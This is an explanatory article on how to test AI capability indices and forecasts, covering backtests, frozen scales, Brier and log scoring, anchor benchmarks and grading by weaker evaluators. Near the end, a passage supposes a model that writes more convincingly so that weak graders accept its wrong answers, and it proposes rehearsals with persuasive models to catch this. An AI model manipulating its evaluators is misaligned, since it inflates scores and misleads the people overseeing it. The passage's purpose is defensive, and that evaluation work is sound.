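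The history of temperature gives some reason to keep looking for such a scale. At first, people could only sort things from cold to hot, and the concept of temperature became more precise as instruments improved. But the final steps in measuring both temperature and earthquakes needed a theory. Kelvin had a theory of heat engines, and seismologists had a theory of how a slipping fault produces waves. AI researchers have scaling laws that predict loss, but no comparable theory of how the tasks a model can do depend on what it has learned.

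## How can a framework be tested against models that do not exist yet?

Researchers can test a measurement framework by checking its predictions, even without a theory of how capability should behave beyond today's models. In a backtest, they fit the framework to older models and compare its predictions with the actual results of recent models they left out. They can also publish predictions about models that nobody has built yet and check them once those models exist.

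### Freezing the framework

The first step is to fix the questions, the difficulty and slope of each benchmark, the scoring formula and the test setup, because a prediction means little if the scale can change after the result comes in.

Epoch AI keeps refitting the live Epoch Capabilities Index and adding tests to it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of 8 July announced 13 more benchmarks, seven of which feed into the index. Updating makes sense for an index that should stay current, but anyone who wants to test it needs a separate frozen copy.

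The frozen setup should include the exact prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. According to Epoch AI, testers often don't report these, which makes mismatched results hard to explain.

A framework whose parameters are fixed in advance can predict how new models will score. Suppose it puts the difficulty of one benchmark at 150 and another at 165, both with a slope of 0.1 per index point. A new model scores 73% on the first, which implies a capability of 160, so the framework predicts 38% on the second. If the model actually scores 60%, the second benchmark implies a capability of 169. No single capability score fits both results, and the nine-point gap measures the framework's error.

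That prediction tests the scale, while a prediction that next year's best model will score 180 tests the trend. A framework can pass one test and fail the other, so a wrong forecast of next year's score doesn't show that the scale is faulty.

Frozen difficulty estimates are least reliable for the hardest benchmarks, which matter most for future models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet. For example, if a benchmark's true difficulty is 180 but its frozen value is 190, the framework predicts 27% for a model that will score 50%. Forecasts should include a wider range to allow for this error.

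### Splitting by date or strength

The next step is to choose a date, fit the framework to models released before it and predict the later ones. Splitting the models at random makes an easier test, because the framework only has to interpolate between models it was fitted to. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a random split to check how well its capability scores predict METR's time horizons, fitting the relation on about 60% of the models and testing it on the rest. The fit was good (R² = 0.85), but this is little evidence that the relation holds for models stronger than any in the data.

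Good results within the existing range can't show which formula to freeze. The same paper compared its logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The curve explained 86.4% of the variation in benchmark scores and the line explained 86.8%. But the two differ near the top of a benchmark, where only the curve turns small score gains into large gains in estimated capability.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, set a harder test by splitting models by strength. They collected the scores of 77 open models on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, programming and similar skills. Three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in these scores. They then fitted logistic curves that predicted success on harder tasks from those three numbers. They fitted the curves to the 47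 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2 7B and used them to predict the results of the other 30.

The harder tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, both of which Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent abilities. The curves predicted where stronger models would start to succeed, and were much more accurate than curves based on training computation. Two arithmetic tasks needed a lower cut-off because too many weaker models could already do them almost perfectly. In a separate test, the researchers used the results of much weaker models to closely predict GPT-4's overall score on two collections of agent tasks.

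Ruan and colleagues also registered their predictions. They published the fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them against new models four months later. By 1 September they had 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, far larger than any model used to fit the formulas. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up well. Those for mathematics problems answered without step-by-step reasoning were "a bit off", though still better than predictions based on training computation.

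This is good evidence that a framework can extend to stronger models of the same kind, but it doesn't show what happens with a different kind of model. OpenAI released its first reasoning models later that September, just after the check ended, and the paper lists more intensive computation at answer time among the things it did not test. The method also needs a new model's scores on the standard benchmarks before it can predict anything else about that model.

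### Splitting at a change of kind

Researchers can fit a framework to models released before a change in training methods, then compare its forecasts with models released afterward. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its trend this way, extrapolating from the start of September 2024. Every model that set a record after that date was a reasoning model, and the forecast was too low.

The paper calls the shortfall slight, but a rough calculation from its figures suggests it was larger. Before spring 2024, the best score had been rising by about 8 points a year on the scale of today's index. At that rate, it would have risen by about 10 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but it rose by 20. A forecaster in September 2024 would probably have predicted somewhat faster gains than 8 points a year, because progress had already sped up in April.

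A real forecaster would also have had less data. The paper seems to have extrapolated capability estimates based on all its benchmarks, including 17 released after the cut-off. A strict backtest would use only the benchmarks and scores that existed at the cut-off.

The trend test also doesn't show whether the scale itself still worked after the change. To find out, researchers could freeze the difficulties fitted to models from before reasoning training, then calculate o1's capability separately from its scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. If the three results agreed, the old scale would still work for the new kind of model, but if the mathematics result were far higher than the other two, a single score would no longer describe o1 well. Refitting the index hides such a disagreement because it adjusts the difficulties to fit the new models.

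We can now check a more recent forecast too. In December 2025 the paper estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 of its units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on today's index (11 to 16). At that rate, the record would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 166 in November 2026, or about 170 at the top of the interval, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174.

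The interval covers only the average trend, and single models can score above or below it, so this miss is less clear than it looks. Epoch has also changed the index since then, which raised GPT-6 Astra's score by three points. Nobody kept a copy of the old version, so it is hard to say how much of the miss came from faster progress and how much from the change to the index.

A framework can be tested on simulated data that includes changes in the pace of progress that haven't happened yet. The researchers simulated 600 models and 30 benchmarks, made the pace of progress double at a known date, and checked whether their method detected the change. With a moderate amount of noise, it did so within two to three months. But when the pace never changed, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered.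 At that average rate, if progress accelerated in one period out of five and the method always detected it, only about 40% of the reported accelerations would be real.

In these simulations, one number described each model's ability, and new benchmarks got harder at a steady pace. The simulations therefore show how quickly the method detects a faster trend if the framework is correct, but they can't show whether the framework is correct.

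### Scoring the forecasts

A forecast should give probabilities, and the scoring rule should reward people for stating what they believe. Such a rule is called proper. The Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), is one example. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new model has a 70% chance of passing a test. Stating 70% gives an expected score of

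0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

and stating 100% gives 0.30, which is worse because lower is better. If the score were the plain gap instead of its square, stating 70% would give 0.42 and stating 100% would give 0.30, so exaggeration would pay.

We can score a forecast with several possible outcomes by taking the logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that happened. The Manifold forecasting market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* divides the possible index scores into eight ranges, and in one snapshot it gave a 29% chance to the range from 170 to 175. If the record stays at 174 until the end of the year, that forecast would score ln 0.29 = −1.24. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave every range the same chance would do worse, scoring ln 0.125 = −2.08.

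The market also shows why freezing matters. If Epoch revises its method or benchmarks, the person who settles the bets may use the new scores, adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. A record of 174 is one point below the next range, so a refit that raises it slightly could change the winning answer without any new model.

A framework should outperform both a forecaster who knows nothing and simple baselines such as "no change", "last year's trend continues" and the average of a model's other scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used some of these baselines on a leaderboard captured in July 2026. Four of its 12 benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. Zhu hid each of the four in turn and predicted 96 models' scores on it from other information.

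| Information used for the prediction | Share of the variation predicted |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 46% |
| Average of the other 11 benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors extracted from the other 11 | 81% |
| Three factors plus other facts about the model | 80% |

A plain average would have predicted slightly more than 75% of the variation, so a framework that predicted 75% would have been no improvement. With the linear methods that predicted best, the three factors did better than the average by a small margin that was unlikely to be due to chance. With methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better.

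Zhu then used the same data to test whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. They did not, because factor analysis kept only one factor for all 12 benchmarks under the rule chosen in advance. This structural test supported a single axis, although the predictive test had shown that a single number left out useful information. The extra factors also helped to predict most of the eight other benchmarks, so the missing information was not specifically about paid work.

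The two results are compatible because a second factor can be too small to pass the structural test and still improve predictions. To pass, it had to stand out from what random data would produce with only 96 models. A framework for future models should be judged mainly by the predictive test, since a minor factor today could become a major one after a change in training. However, all of Zhu's models came from one snapshot, so the study predicted scores on hidden tests, not the scores of later models.

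### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Researchers can publish a framework's predictions before the next model is released, along with the result that would count against the framework. Otherwise, it is easy to find a reason why a failed prediction was nearly right.

Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. One was that removing the influence of release date would reduce the leading factor's share of the common variance by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, and Zhu reported the hypothesis as failed. But the 95% interval ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so the data could hardly show whether the true fall reached 15 points.

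A failure rule should take this uncertainty into account. For example, a framework could give a 90% range for each of 20 future scores, and fail if more than four scores fall outside their ranges. If the ranges are right and the errors are independent, the framework will fail about 4% of the time. The rule should also consider the width of the ranges, because a framework that predicts "between 0% and 100%" will never miss.

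### Linking one generation of tests to the next

Models eventually score near the maximum on fixed tests, so evaluators have to add harder tests without changing the scale. They usually do this with anchor tests, which they give to both older and newer models. They estimate the anchors' difficulties first, hold those estimates fixed, and place all the other tests and models relative to the anchors.

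*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) linked benchmarks this way to estimate how fast the price of a given level of capability is falling. To qualify as an anchor, a benchmark needed at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and still had to distinguish between the newer models. Ten of 64 benchmarks qualified, and they ranked models similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs.

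An anchor question must be equally hard for equally capable models of both generations, a property called measurement invariance. To check a question, researchers group models by overall score and compare how the two generations do on it within each group.

| Overall score on the anchor tests | Older models that solve the question | Newer models that solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
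| 60% | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| 80% | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

In every row, the newer models' odds of solving the question are three times those of older models with the same overall score. In the middle row, for example, the odds are 3 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. On a scale with a slope of 0.1 per index point, that makes the question ln 3 / 0.1 = 11 points easier for the newer generation. Perhaps the question leaked into their training data, or a new training method taught exactly the skill it needs, and in both cases it is a bad anchor. The comparison has to be between models with the same overall score because newer models do better on most questions simply by being more capable.

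The check compares each anchor with the rest, so it can't detect a shift that all of them share. If one anchor out of ten has become 11 points easier for new models, it stands out and researchers can drop it. If all ten have, none stands out and every new model looks 11 points stronger than it is. If six have, the average shift is 6.6 points, so the six faulty anchors look 4.4 points too easy and the four sound ones look 6.6 points too hard, which makes the sound anchors appear to be the worse ones.

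Zhu found something close to that case. Of the nine anchors this kind of check could cover, six behaved differently for models released in different years. Leaked questions could explain this, but Zhu points out that models from different years also differ in other ways, such as reasoning training. Zhu had planned a more direct test, comparing models released before and after each benchmark's publication, but this was impossible for seven of the ten anchors because they were older than nearly all the models.

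Zhu then removed the six flagged anchors and recalculated everything. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scores, but the distances between models did change. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, the price of a given capability fell by 59% a year with all ten anchors and by 32% without the six. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for errors in those estimates, the figures were 40% and 29%, a difference that could be due to chance.

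Comparing rankings is therefore not enough to test a link. Researchers should remove some anchors and recalculate the result people will use, such as points gained per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did something similar by removing random sets of benchmarks 100 times. In 95% of cases, estimated progress was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to the original 0.55. This suggests that no single benchmark drives the trend, but random removal will rarely remove all the tests that share a flaw.

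The paper also checked for one such flaw, that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks whose results they publish. It compared recent benchmarks for which major developers had published results with recent benchmarks for which they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to less than three months of progress, but the difference could have been due to chance.

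### Few breaks and few independent models

Backtests can only use breaks that have already happened, and there are few good benchmark scores from before 2023. Reasoning training is the one clear change of kind since then. A framework with an even chance of surviving each such change would pass one backtest half the time and three in a row one time in eight. Researchers also design backtests knowing what happened, so someone who builds a framework in 2026 may choose its tests and formula partly because they know reasoning models arrived.

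The number of models in a backtest can also give a false impression of how much evidence there is. Leaderboards often list one model several times, at different reasoning settings. Suppose 100 entries are really 20 models at five settings each, and the prediction errors for settings of the same model have a correlation of 0.9. The entries are then worth

100 / (1 + 4 × 0.9) ≈ 22

independent ones. Zhu's 96 models in the leaderboard study included near-duplicates of this kind, but keeping only the 89 distinct models left the advantage of the three factors almost unchanged.

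Distinct models can also be related through distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, often without saying so. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* mentions the possibility that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. Ruan and colleagues found that they could predict the effect of better prompting about as accurately from 12 well-chosen models as from all 47. Testing fewer models makes such studies cheaper, but the result also suggests that the other 35 models added little new information.

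The rule that four misses in 20 predictions count as failure is also less reliable when the predictions share errors. If all 20 concern the same model and it turns out unexpectedly strong, most of them will miss. Evaluators should therefore spread their predictions over models from several developers and count each model as roughly one test.

### When nobody has the answer key

Some problems remain easy to check even when nobody can solve them. A tester can multiply two large prime numbers and ask a model to recover them from the product. Longer primes make the task harder, while checking an answer still takes one multiplication. Testers can also ask for formal proofs of open mathematical problems, because a computer can verify each step.

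A test can use existing programs as its answer key. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, models must rebuild such programs from scratch, including some that are tens of thousands of lines long. The original presumably shows what the copy should do, so nobody has to write a solution by hand. Epoch AI lets the models work for weeks at a time, and the best score in July was 56%.

Such tests can extend a scale well past the level of the best people, but mostly for one kind of work. That kind of work also suits reinforcement learning, so models will tend to be strongest at it. A scale based only on these tests would probably overstate how well models do other work. Evaluators could estimate the size of this overstatement today, while people can still grade both kinds of work, but they would have to assume that it stays the same for later models.

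Work that needs judgment raises the problem of graders who know less than the model. Researchers can rehearse this situation now by letting students, or older AI models, grade answers that experts have already checked. Suppose the weak graders accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time then gets a score of

0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66%,

and one that is right 80% of the time gets 78%. Anyone who knows the graders' error rates can work backwards from the scores to 60% and 80%.

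The correction fails if the graders' error rates change. Suppose a new model is also right 60% of the time but writes more convincingly, so that the graders accept 60% of its wrong answers. Its score is 78%, which the old correction turns into 80%. The new model therefore appears to have gained 20 points, although it is no more accurate. A rehearsal should include models set up to persuade the graders, and experts should keep checking a sample of the grades for as long as they can.

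Epoch AI and METR both tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release. Early access lets evaluators find out that a test has saturated while there is still time to write a harder one, and register predictions before any scores are public. But it is limited to models that a developer has already trained and is willing to show them.

Developers can test their own models first, but their internal scales may be hard to connect to public ones. Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, but few results link the internal tests with the public ones. Suppose each model tested both ways gives an estimate of the offset between the two scales, with an independent error of four points. Averaging four such estimates would leave an error of two points, and adding more internal benchmarks would not reduce it. Running a fixed set of public tests on every internal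 model would reduce it, and would also let outsiders score the predictions they had registered.
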